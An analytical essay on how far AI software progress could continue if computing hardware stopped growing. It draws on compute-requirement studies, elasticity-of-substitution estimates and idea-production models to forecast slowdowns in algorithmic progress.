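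All these comparisons show that software improvements can work without newer machines, but not that researchers could have found them without newer machines. The developers of modern solvers tested their ideas on modern computers, often on thousands of sample problems. Stockfish's developers test a proposed change by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers. Many changes are worth only a few rating points, too few to detect in a small number of games. A real hardware freeze in 1994 would have left chess programmers with far fewer test games.

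### Does scarcity change the direction of research or its total?

Economists have long argued that when an input becomes scarce, inventors look for ways to use less of it or to replace it. The American Civil War, for example, suddenly cut off most of the American cotton that British mills relied on, and the main alternative, Indian cotton, was harder to clean and prepare. W. Walker Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found a surge of British patents for machines that addressed these problems. This is good evidence that scarcity changed what the British invented, but weaker evidence that it made them more inventive overall, since the same engineers might otherwise have improved something else.

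Some of DeepSeek's work fits this pattern. Its engineers wrote low-level code to hide the delays caused by the H800's slow links, which recovered some of the lost speed. A company with unrestricted H100s had much less reason to do this. DeepSeek also compressed attention memory, which saves compute on any chip. But it was a small company trying to offer cheap models, so it might have developed this compression even without export controls.

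A freeze would redirect effort more strongly than the controls did. Laboratories employ many people to build larger clusters and keep larger training runs stable, and some of them could work on efficiency instead. If twice as much effort went into efficiency, and returns to effort stayed constant, as METR found in the speedrun, Patel and Han's rate of software progress would rise from 1.57× a year to 1.57², or about 2.5× a year. This assumption is generous because the people who switched might be less suited to the work and would need chips for their experiments.

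Even so, total progress would slow. With training compute growing 4× a year and software improving 1.57× a year, effective compute grows about 6.3× a year. Under the freeze, it would grow 2.5× a year. To keep up the old pace on the same chips, software progress would have to rise from 1.57× to about 6.3× a year, and nothing in the speedrun, in China or in the history of solvers suggests that scarcity alone has such a large effect.

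## Do experiments or ideas limit algorithmic research?

A full-size test in the NanoGPT speedrun takes so little compute that contributors ran short of ideas before they ran short of compute. At a frontier laboratory, a full-size test would mean training another flagship model, so researchers there test ideas on much smaller models and try to predict the effect on the large one. The better their predictions, the less compute their research needs.

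### From a small test to the final run

Researchers typically first test a new method on a model that trains within hours on a few chips. If it lowers the loss there, they try it at several larger sizes to see whether the gain holds. They then test it together with the other changes they want in the next model, because improvements can overlap or interfere. Only methods that pass these tests go into the final run.

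The compute needed at each stage depends on how many ideas pass the previous one. Suppose each stage uses ten times as much compute per idea as the one before. If one idea in ten passes, every stage uses the same total compute, but if one in three passes, each stage uses over three times as much as the last, and the largest tests use most of the compute. Small tests that reliably weed out bad ideas therefore save a lot of compute.

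OpenAI began large "derisking runs" for GPT-4.5 about a year before the real training run, according to a summary by the Japanese company Timewell. The team started from GPT-4's architecture, which it knew to be stable, and added new elements one at a time. It checked whether each still helped as the models grew, and many did not. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

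A method can fail in this way because it builds in knowledge that a small model lacks but a large one learns from its data anyway, or because it makes training unstable only in long runs. The best learning rate also changes with model size, so a new method can do better in a small test just because its settings suit that size.

The opposite error is to discard a method that would have worked in a larger model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, as would reasoning training. Both probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers could have had these ideas early, and in some cases did, but they needed large models to see that the methods worked.

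### What researchers at the laboratories report

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee while compute kept growing as usual. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress. One said experiments were already queued for chips. Small experiments were an exception, since writing the code usually takes longer than running it.

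The five researchers disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. The interviewers asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if the AI copies ran every experiment at the smallest useful scale. One researcher answered 5%, another 15% to 20%, and a third tenfold. A fourth expected a massive speedup, and the fifth ranked it above removing every bug, which they estimated would give a 1.5× to 2× speedup. Because the answers vary so widely, the interviews provide little evidence about how much compute research needs. The interviewers also found the five through their own professional contacts, and conducted the interviews before reasoning models and capable coding agents existed.

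Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google's Gemini models, guessed in another 2024 interview that ten times more compute would make the Gemini program "maybe five times faster" (quoted in *How do top AI labs vet architecture/algorithm changes?*). If the relationship is a power law, the speed of progress is proportional to compute to the power of about 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5. His interviewer asked why labs didn't then move compute from large training runs to experiments. Douglas replied that every pre-training team has to decide how to divide compute between the two, and that large runs provide information researchers can't get otherwise.

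In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that compute bottlenecks would be strong, but saw a lot of room for disagreement. People inside the laboratories know far more about their own experiments than outsiders do. But they may overrate the importance of chips, because a queue for chips is easier to notice than a good idea that nobody has had.

### How much compute past innovations took

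*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 or their immediate predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He also estimated the speed of the hardware, since some methods need many chips at once but only for a short time.

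The table shows six of Barnett's estimates. The last column, which is not his, is based on an H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

| Innovation | Year | Reported experiments (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 8 years |
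| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 8 weeks |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 9 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 31 years |

Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute in total. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently and get a mathematically identical result, so researchers don't need to train a whole model to check them. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. One method for splitting a model across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

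Barnett then estimated that limiting researchers to either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that neither compute caps alone nor American export controls are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The share would be much lower for recent work. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and all eight of the innovations that Barnett dates to 2024 took more than that. Seven of them took over 6 × 10²². Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 3.4×. Hardware speed grew 2.1× a year. The price of the same chip performance fell by only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in compute.

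Still, these amounts are tiny compared with a frontier laboratory's supply. If OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used half for research, it could have run all the reported experiments for multi-token prediction in under 20 minutes, assuming it could divide the work perfectly among the chips. If Barnett's trend continues, the median innovation with significant compute needs will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would be less than an hour of OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

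So if compute limits research at OpenAI, most of OpenAI's research compute must go to work that Barnett could not count. He leaves out unpublished failed experiments, the earlier research behind each innovation, and most later tests at larger scale. He also covers only pre-training and has no information on methods that companies keep secret. His totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used but, as he points out, not on the compute they needed, because with less they would probably have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones earlier.

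Josephson argued that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. One reply was that the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the compute used in current frontier runs. Barnett's figure for the Transformer is in the same range. All the models in the original Transformer paper ran on one machine with eight chips of an older type than the V100.

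The reply also concedes that these three advances are not typical, because very large advances are probably the easiest to notice in small tests, and that the versions companies use today probably came from larger experiments. Barnett's list supports the second point. Grouped-query attention, a later version of multi-query attention, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts took sixty times as much. A laboratory might therefore find a major new idea with little compute, then use thousands of times more to make it work well in large models.

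Josephson adds that the experiments labs consider "small" have grown. Tests on dozens or hundreds of H100s are small compared with a frontier run, but they would have been very large a few years ago. He thinks these medium-sized tests let researchers find methods that depend on scale without constantly doing frontier runs.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

A small test can be useful even if the method doesn't help in it. Suppose a method's compute-equivalent gain is 0.8 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.0 at 10²⁰ and 1.25 at 10²¹. The first test alone would suggest that the method is harmful. But the gain grows by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. If this trend continued, the gain would be about 3 at 10²⁵ FLOP, and researchers could discover a scale-dependent innovation without a large run.

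OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known example of such a prediction. The team trained smaller models with the same method and fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants. They accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also predicted the share of a set of programming problems it would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

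These predictions can take very little compute. Barnett estimates that Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.2% of the compute for the largest model's final training run.

Small models can also help researchers choose settings for large ones. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 how to adjust a network's initial weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay the same as the network gets wider, which removes one reason small tests mislead. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, and got better results than OpenAI had published for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as one full training run.

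Choosing between two methods requires much more precision than predicting how well one of them will do, because loss changes slowly with compute. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 lowers the reducible part of the loss by only 1.7%, and a gain of 2 lowers it by about 6%. If researchers' prediction for the large run is off by 3%, they can't tell whether a method with a gain of 1.2 helps. Laboratories collect many gains this small, and larger tests may be the only way to confirm some of them.

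Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's Mark Chen told Big Technology that the company projects each new model's performance from all its earlier models, and he described GPT-4.5 as the expected next point on that trend. Yet OpenAI later built GPT-5 from a smaller model with more post-training. OpenAI could correctly predict how well a large model would do on certain measures, but it could not tell from that alone whether the model would be the best use of its chips.

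There is less evidence that researchers can predict the results of post-training than those of pre-training. Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted the second half of a reinforcement-learning run from the first half, which is an extrapolation by a factor of two. For GPT-4's pre-training, the factor was in the thousands. As laboratories move more effort to post-training, they may have to rely more on tests close to full size.

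### One formula for people and chips

Economists describe how far people can make up for missing chips with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is labour, and F is research effort, which determines how fast software improves. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

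Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb–Douglas function. When σ is 0, research needs compute and labour in a fixed proportion.

The table shows research effort for several values of σ, starting from K = L = F = 1 and with γ = 0.5:

| Elasticity σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises tenfold | Compute halves |
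|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The first three rows are nearly the same for small changes but differ greatly when labour rises tenfold, so everyday experience at a laboratory may not reveal the elasticity σ. Douglas's guess about Gemini does not settle σ either, because it concerns how much extra compute speeds up progress, not how easily researchers could replace compute.

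### Two opposite estimates from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, Whitfill and Wu collected or guessed the number of employees H, the average wage w, the price of compute r and the amount of research compute. They had 27 observations.

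If companies minimise their costs, the CES formula implies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The slope of the line relating compute per employee to the price ratio is therefore an estimate of σ. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allowed for errors in the data. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if the relative price of compute halved.

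This baseline assumes that a given number of FLOP is equally useful for research whatever the size of the largest models. But researchers who need to test ideas near the frontier get fewer tests from the same FLOP as training runs grow. In their alternative model, Whitfill and Wu replaced K in the production function with the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute in the company's frontier training runs, and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. This change adds a term for training compute to the equation:

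ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The elasticity cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. In this version, extra researchers add almost nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

The result reverses because the baseline model treats compute as the input that companies buy, while the alternative model treats it as frontier-sized experiments. Compute gets cheaper, with price-performance improving 1.3× a year by Barnett's figure, but training runs grow 4× a year, so the cost of a frontier-sized experiment roughly triples annually. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that they were replacing labour with the input if it was getting cheaper, but that they could not do without it if it was getting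 more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

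The last row uses wages in each company's area to isolate price changes that the company did not cause. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout. That is generous for the baseline, because calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, and a σ below 1 would make the inputs complements.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of both estimates. Whitfill and Wu's only source was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the frontier-experiments estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits the data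 almost perfectly. The estimate of σ then depends on how the number of employees varied with prices among observations with similar training compute.

Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies a very different ratio, though the two sources may define "training" differently. The larger problem is that the ratio probably changes over time, since an error by the same factor everywhere would do no harm. Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centers while the growth of training runs slowed, so they had more compute relative to the size of a run.

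Whitfill and Wu list other weaknesses. Their employee counts include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources, and they had to guess which chips some companies were using. Their formula treats all workers as equally skilled. They also can't be sure which of their models is right. Adding training compute changed the baseline's estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. But if both models are wrong, the added term could just as well have made the estimate worse.

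The longer history of AI research makes it hard to believe that the elasticity of substitution between raw compute and research labour is very low. According to a comment in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, while research labour at the frontier has grown by only three or four. If research needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, adding more of one of them should have helped very little for a long period.

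The frontier-experiments model avoids this problem, because experiments grew in size along with the frontier and their number changed far less. But the model implies that small experiments lose their value as the largest run grows, which needs an explanation. The Transformer came from experiments that are tiny by today's standards, and companies still use it. The truth may lie between the two models, with old results keeping much of their value while new methods need somewhat larger tests.

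A direct test would help more than better data. For example, an experiment could randomly give research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill also conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing evidence is weaker than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

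### Would experiments get more expensive during a freeze?

During a freeze, the number of experiments researchers could run would depend on how much compute each useful experiment needed. There are three simple possibilities:

- A useful experiment always needs the same number of FLOP.
- It needs a fixed fraction of the largest training run.
- It needs 2.5 times as much compute every year, the growth rate that Barnett found, whatever happens to the largest run.

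The table applies these to the earlier three-year example, in which research compute rises from 10.6 million H100-equivalents to 13.6 million in a freeze with reallocation, or to 166 million without a freeze. It assumes the largest run stays the same size in a freeze and otherwise grows 4× a year.

| Compute needed per experiment | Experiments per year after a three-year freeze, relative to the start | Same, without a freeze |
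|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.3× | 16× |
| Fixed fraction of the largest run | 1.3× | 0.25× |
| Grows 2.5× a year | 0.08× | 1× |

If experiments must be a fixed fraction of the largest training run, they stop growing when that run does. Researchers would then have about five times as many near-frontier experiments each year as they would without a freeze. Without a freeze, the number of these experiments would fall because the largest run grows faster than the world's stock of chips, though laboratories have so far avoided much of this decline by taking a larger share of the stock. A freeze would ease the shortage of experiments, but researchers would lose the gains from larger models.

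In the third case, after three years each experiment would need 16 times as much compute as at the start, and researchers could run only about a twelfth as many.

Past data don't clearly support any of these cases. The compute used to develop the innovations Barnett studied grew by 2.5× a year, which is faster than if needs had been constant but slower than the growth in compute for the largest training runs. Some of this growth probably happened because researchers used the extra hardware they had, and some because they were developing methods for ever larger models. Both causes would largely disappear in a freeze. If experiments also grew because researchers had already found the improvements that show up in small tests, that cause would remain. We can't separate these three causes using Barnett's figures, so the third case is best treated as a pessimistic bound.

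Post-training could push compute requirements towards that bound. If researchers train models on tasks that take hours instead of minutes, each attempt uses more compute even if the model stays the same size. But a company that found better ways to extrapolate would get more from the same chips. In the frontier-experiments model, doubling x has the same effect as doubling research compute.

### Why a flat supply differs from a cut

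One commenter on Josephson's article guessed that algorithmic progress would be about half as fast if researchers' compute were suddenly cut to a fifth. After such a cut, frontier models would still be as large as before, so researchers would need the same large tests to improve on them but could run far fewer. If σ were near zero, their research effort would fall in proportion to their compute.

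If supply and labour both stay flat, effort in the production function stays at its starting value of 1 for every value of σ. Each year's experiments also add to what researchers know. Progress could still slow because new improvements become harder to find or need larger tests, but it would not drop as soon as the freeze began.

The elasticity matters in a freeze mainly when a laboratory tries to make up for the missing growth in computing power by hiring more researchers. If σ is around 2.6, a tenfold increase in labour raises research effort more than fourfold in the example above. If σ is near zero, hiring adds little because the new researchers have to share the same chips.

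## How fast would progress slow if experiment compute stopped growing?

With experiment compute held flat, software would improve more slowly if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Laboratories have so far added chips and staff every year, so their past pace doesn't show how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### An equation for finding improvements

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use an equation that economists have long applied to research:

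dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, the factor that turns training compute into effective compute, E is experiment compute, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much a larger research effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed of research, and if λ is 0.5, doubling E raises it by 41%. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

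growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

METR fitted nearly the same formula to the NanoGPT speedrun, with human effort in place of experiment compute.

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the main version of their model because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck and because this keeps the mathematics simple.

Now suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate g_E. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, software progress speeds up, which makes A^β grow faster too. If E^λ grows more slowly, software progress slows down. The growth rate of A therefore settles where the two grow equally fast:

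long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × g_E

If the growth rate of compute halves, software progress eventually halves as well.

### A forecast for slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues use this result to forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI systems complete with 50% reliability. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute also grew roughly exponentially. If the time horizon is a power law of effective compute, and training and experiment compute grow together, the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute.

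The power law was checked on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so A is about constant. The logarithm of the time horizon should then rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. Most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and the Llama measurements on METR's own tasks were less careful than METR's usual ones.

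Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% when the researchers corrected for differences in how well each model balanced size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. The check covers only the link from compute to the time horizon, not how experiments lead to better software, which matters more for a freeze.

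The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then handle one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same tasks is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the line does bend downwards for large models, the delays are much longer. For example, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

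OpenAI's compute keeps growing throughout this forecast. The forecast also assumes that software progress adjusts immediately when compute growth changes. This assumption makes the delays somewhat too long even if the equation is right.

### What the equation implies for a freeze

If experiment compute stopped growing, software progress would take a very long time to settle at zero. The long-run formula gives zero progress when compute growth is zero, but it describes where progress eventually settles, not the rate from the first day of a freeze.

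Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition to the long-run rate of software progress because they calculate that half the gap closes within months. They attribute this to the rapid growth of compute, and they expect the transition to take slightly longer in a slowdown. Near the long-run rate, the time needed to close half the gap (the half-life) is ln 2 / (λ × g_E). Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7× a year after late 2022. If λ is 1, the half-life is about six months when compute grows that fast and about three years when it grows only 1.25× a year. As growth approaches zero, the half-life becomes infinitely long, so the transition can't be ignored if compute stops growing.

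With E constant, the equation has a simple solution. A^β then rises by the same amount every year, so

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate of A when the freeze begins and t is the time since then. After t years the growth rate has fallen to g/(1 + βgt). Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive a more general solution for changing inputs, which reduces to this one when the inputs are constant.

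The table shows the formula's results for software that was improving 3× a year before the freeze, so g is ln 3, or about 1.1. Neither paper includes this calculation.

| β | Total gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Yearly pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old trend continues) | 3.0× | 9.0× | 27× | 3.0× |
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 4.4× | 7.0× | 1.5× |
| 1 | 2.1× | 3.2× | 4.3× | 1.3× |
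| 2 | 1.8× | 2.3× | 2.8× | 1.2× |

Progress never stops in this model, but most of the gain comes early. When β is 1, the growth rate halves in the first 11 months, and three years of research after the freeze produce as much improvement as 1.3 years did before it. When β is 0.5, they produce as much as 1.8 years did.

Given the slope of 0.45 and no growth in training compute, a 4.3-fold gain in software over three years would roughly double the time horizon. If software kept improving 3× a year and training compute kept growing 4× a year, the time horizon would become about 30 times longer over the same period. Much of that difference comes from the halt in training compute growth, which affects the models directly whatever the value of β.

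Experiment compute need not stay flat, because laboratories could move chips from customers to research. In the earlier example where they do this, they have about a third more research compute on average over the three years, even though some chips break down. If β and λ are both 1, this raises the three-year gain from 4.3× to about 5.4×.

### How much is known about β

Past growth provides little information about β. Erdil and colleagues point out that when research inputs and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data are enough to estimate only the ratio λ/β. Suppose experiment compute and software efficiency had both grown 3× a year. That history would fit λ = β = 0.5 and λ = β = 2 equally well, but over a three-year freeze, software efficiency would rise 7.0-fold with the first pair and only 2.8-fold with the second.

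Ho and Whitfill estimated λ/β for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7× a year and staff about 2.3×. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, so combined research inputs grew about 3.2× a year. Software progress was about 3× a year, which makes λ/β about 0.95. When they measured research input by counting published papers instead, their central estimates were above 1, with very wide intervals. They consider the separate values of λ and β too poorly measured to rely on.

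One can still put a rough upper limit on β. Doubling the number of experiments run at once should at most double the speed of research, because some experiments duplicate each other and some have to wait for the results of others. This suggests λ is at most 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of economic studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. If λ is at most 1 and λ/β is 0.95, β is at most about 1.05, and the row for β = 2 looks too pessimistic.

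That limit depends on the disputed rate of software progress. If the true rate were 1.57× a year, as in Patel and Han's small models, λ/β would be only about 0.4, and β could be 2 or more. A faster rate would imply a lower β. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a rate of 3.5× a year from growth in the time horizon, but their 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×.

Other evidence covers a wide range:

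- In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR found β of about 0, over a single doubling of training speed.
- METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses values from 0.3 to 1, which its author, Thomas Kwa, describes as educated guesses.
- For productivity in the whole US economy, economists have estimated β at about 3.1, assuming that λ is 1.

The last estimate is a poor guide to AI software. Productivity grew by only 1.4% a year between 1948 and 2014, and it moved so closely with the number of researchers that Erdil and colleagues treat the 67 years of data as about three independent observations. When they estimated both exponents together, β was 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. They could not firmly establish that the measure of research effort affected productivity.

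Uncertainty about β has less effect on the share of progress that would remain. If software was growing at its long-run rate before the freeze, then βg equals λ times the old growth rate of research inputs, so we can calculate the slowdown without knowing how fast software was improving. If Ho and Whitfill's research inputs stopped growing, three years of a freeze would bring as much progress as 1.3 years at the old pace with λ = 1, or 1.7 years with λ = 0.5.

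The total efficiency gain still depends heavily on the starting rate. At 1.57× a year, 1.3 to 1.7 years of progress makes software 1.8 to 2.2 times as efficient. At 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess with post-training included, the gain is about 20 to 55 times. A freeze would take away a similar share of progress in both cases, but progress would still be rapid if it was extremely rapid before.

### Hiring more researchers

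In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour, L:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The part in brackets is the Cobb–Douglas function, and α is the weight of labour. The long-run growth rate becomes

(λ/β) × [(1−α) × g_E + α × g_L]

where g_L is the growth rate of labour. If compute is flat, the first term disappears, but the second remains as long as laboratories keep hiring. Software progress then falls towards a positive rate instead of towards zero.

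Whitfill and colleagues calculate that when staff keep growing at their usual rate, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They set α, the weight of labour, at 0.67 and cite Ho and Whitfill, whose estimate actually gives 0.67 to compute and 0.33 to labour. The mix-up changes the 45% by only a few percentage points, because compute is still growing in that case and also enlarges training runs. It matters more if compute stops growing, because labour is then the only input that can grow.

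Whitfill and colleagues put the growth of OpenAI's staff at 1.6× a year, well below the 2.3× in Ho and Whitfill's estimate. With growth of 1.6×, λ/β at 0.95 and α at 0.33, software progress would eventually settle at about 1.16× a year. With α at 0.67 it would settle at about 1.35×. Over three years, hiring at this rate has a modest effect:

| Total gain after 3 years, starting from 3× a year | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
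|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stay constant | 7.0× | 4.3× | 2.8× |
| Staff grow 1.6× a year, α = 0.33 | 8.1× | 5.1× | 3.4× |
| Staff grow 1.6× a year, α = 0.67 | 9.5× | 6.3× | 4.4× |

Hiring matters more in a longer freeze. When β is 1 and α is 0.33, ten years of flat compute bring a 12-fold gain with constant staff and a 26-fold gain with growing staff. But staff growing 1.6× a year would increase 110-fold over those ten years, which is hardly realistic for a human workforce.

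The weight of labour might also be lower than 0.33. METR's model uses the same basic equation with a range of 0.12 to 0.35. METR found that the choice of weight had little effect on when AI would automate AI research, because both compute and labour grow quickly in its forecast. That finding would not hold if compute stopped growing.

Laboratories might hire more researchers during a freeze than they otherwise would, because they could spend some of the money meant for chips that nobody can deliver. Whitfill and colleagues expect growth in staff and in compute to slow together, since the same investment pays for both. That makes sense if investors lose interest, but not necessarily if the chip factories stop. The extra researchers would add less than the table suggests if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, the value the Cobb–Douglas function assumes.

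### A lower estimate of what compute adds

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gives experiment compute less weight. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI systems will fully automate coding and when they will become much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Drawing on interviews and surveys, the developers estimate that ten times more experiment compute produces about 2.5 times more research effort, so effort rises with compute to the power of 0.4. Sholto Douglas's guess about Gemini implies a power of about 0.7, and the ranges in METR's model imply 0.5 to 0.9.

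The developers expect experiment compute to grow about 3× a year at first and about 2× a year by 2030. They estimate that this growth alone would increase research effort by 1.3× to 1.55× a year, while growth in human labour would increase it by 1.1× to 1.2×. Experiment compute would therefore account for around 70% of the growth in research effort. Each extra chip adds relatively little, but the number of chips grows fast enough to outweigh this.

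If experiment compute stopped growing, software progress would not slow at first, but it would eventually fall to about 30% of its usual rate. The developers estimate that it would average about half its usual rate over the first 12 years. Growth in training compute, which they count as roughly half of all progress, would stop at the same time, so overall progress would run at about a quarter of its usual rate.

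They also ran the full model with the growth of both training and experiment compute stopped, using the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers:

| When compute stops growing | AI fully automates coding |
|---|---|
| No stop | 2030 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 |

A freeze starting in 2027 makes the remaining wait about four times as long, while one starting in 2029 less than doubles it, from 1.2 years to 2.2. The later freeze has a smaller effect because laboratories would already have most of the compute they needed to reach the goal, and software progress would have little time to slow. In these runs, AI systems also take over a growing share of coding, so the results do not isolate the effect of flat compute on human research.

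In the three-year example, if software was improving 3× a year at its long-run rate, the middle of the developers' ranges implies a β of about 0.43. With human labour still growing as they expect, software would become about 10 times as efficient in three years, about twice the 5.1-fold gain from the Cobb–Douglas version with β = 1. In the AI Futures version, past progress required less growth in research effort, so laboratories lose less progress when some of that growth stops.

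### What these models leave out

All of these calculations assume that a gain in software efficiency is equally useful at every scale. If part of the old 3× a year came from larger training runs, that part would end as soon as runs stopped growing, rather than declining gradually as in the table. In past data, gains from larger training runs could easily be mistaken for gains from more experiments, because both kinds of compute grew together. Forethought estimated a gain of about 1.9× a year for a fixed budget. Starting from that rate with β = 1, efficiency would rise 2.9-fold over three years of flat compute, instead of the 4.3-fold from a starting rate of 3×.

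The equation also treats every improvement as equally dependent on compute. If Josephson is right that the largest advances need the most compute, flat compute would slow the most valuable improvements more than a single λ implies, while small efficiency gains might continue at almost the same pace.

Progress in software can also come in jumps. Erdil and colleagues tracked the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 and found a sudden gain in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks, so they include random jumps in some versions of their equation. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was a comparable change for language models. Another change like it during a freeze could bring more progress than the smooth curve predicts for the whole freeze.

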